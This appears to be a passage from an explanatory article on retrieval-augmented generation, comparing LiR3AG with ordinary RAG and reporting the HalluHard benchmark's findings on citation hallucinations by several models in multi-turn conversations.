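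The fairer test uses Qwen3-8B for every step. LiR3AG then scored 34.4 on MuSiQue, 10.5 points above ordinary RAG without thinking and 3.5 below ordinary RAG with thinking, so arranging the evidence recovered three quarters of the gain from thinking. On MultiHop-RAG it scored 63.4, about two points above ordinary RAG with thinking. Ordinary models can do much of the work of connecting retrieved facts, but at this model size thinking still scored higher on MuSiQue, the hardest of these sets.

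LiR3AG also cut output tokens by 98% and total time by 58.6% on average, compared with reasoning models. A 98% cut would leave few tokens beyond the final answer, so the token count probably omits the steps that GPT-4o mini writes. The time figure better measures the saving because it covers the whole process.

Bad passages cause part of the delay in ordinary RAG. In 39% of 500 reasoning traces on HotpotQA, Qwen3 compared the passages with its own knowledge or used that knowledge to fill gaps, usually because the passages were irrelevant. This often led to long, repetitive reasoning. A filter could make a reasoning model cheaper to run even if accuracy didn't improve. These experiments don't cover models that can search again when they find a gap. GPT-5 mini could do this on BrowseComp-Plus, where longer thinking helped it.

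### Longer conversations

All the numerical comparisons so far use questions with short answers, which may overstate the accuracy of systems with search. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with thinking and web search answers 95% of SimpleQA questions correctly. The paper's own benchmark requires longer answers, with citations, over a three-turn conversation. Each conversation starts with one of 950 questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines or programming, and a second language model reads each answer and writes the next question.

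Outside programming, the judge samples five claims from each answer, searches for the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist, the citation is wrong, or the source doesn't support the claim. The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number the judge could check. This differs from the hallucination ratio for short questions because a true statement with an unsuitable citation counts as a hallucination, and a question the model declines may contribute no claims. In programming, the judge checks the whole answer for invented packages and functions.

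The table gives average hallucination rates for models from 2025, so newer models may do better.

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | – |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 76.8% | – |
| GLM-4.7 | 77.1% | – |
| Kimi K2 | 80.1% | – |

Search halved the error rate for Opus 4.5 but lowered GPT-5.2's by less than a third. Even at a 30% error rate, an answer with five claims would contain at least one unsupported claim 83% of the time if errors were independent. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure is probably lower.

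Search mostly fixes the citations themselves. Citing a real source for something it doesn't support is a more common error and harder to remove. In the paper's example, a model correctly cites the SimpleQA paper but claims that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", although the test's answers are supposed to stay the same over time. A validator would have to read the source to catch this. The benchmark's judge does so, and on about 120 claims, its verdicts on whether the source supported the claim matched people's 88% of the time. Two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

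Errors also carry over between turns. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* reports that 3–20% of incorrect references reappear later in the conversation, and that models hallucinate more in later turns when they have to cite sources. In programming, the hallucination rate falls in later turns as the questions become narrower. A pipeline that checks only the latest answer would leave earlier mistakes in the conversation, where the model can build on them.

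Models were fairly good at declining to answer questions about things that didn't exist. They did worse on obscure but real topics, where they had enough information to attempt an answer and filled in the missing details with likely guesses.

Turning on thinking reduced hallucinations in the GPT models, but DeepSeek-Reasoner showed no improvement. Fan and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not necessarily help further. One reason is that stronger reasoning can produce longer answers with more claims. At the same 30% rate of unsupported claims, an answer with twenty claims contains six on average, compared with three in an answer with ten.
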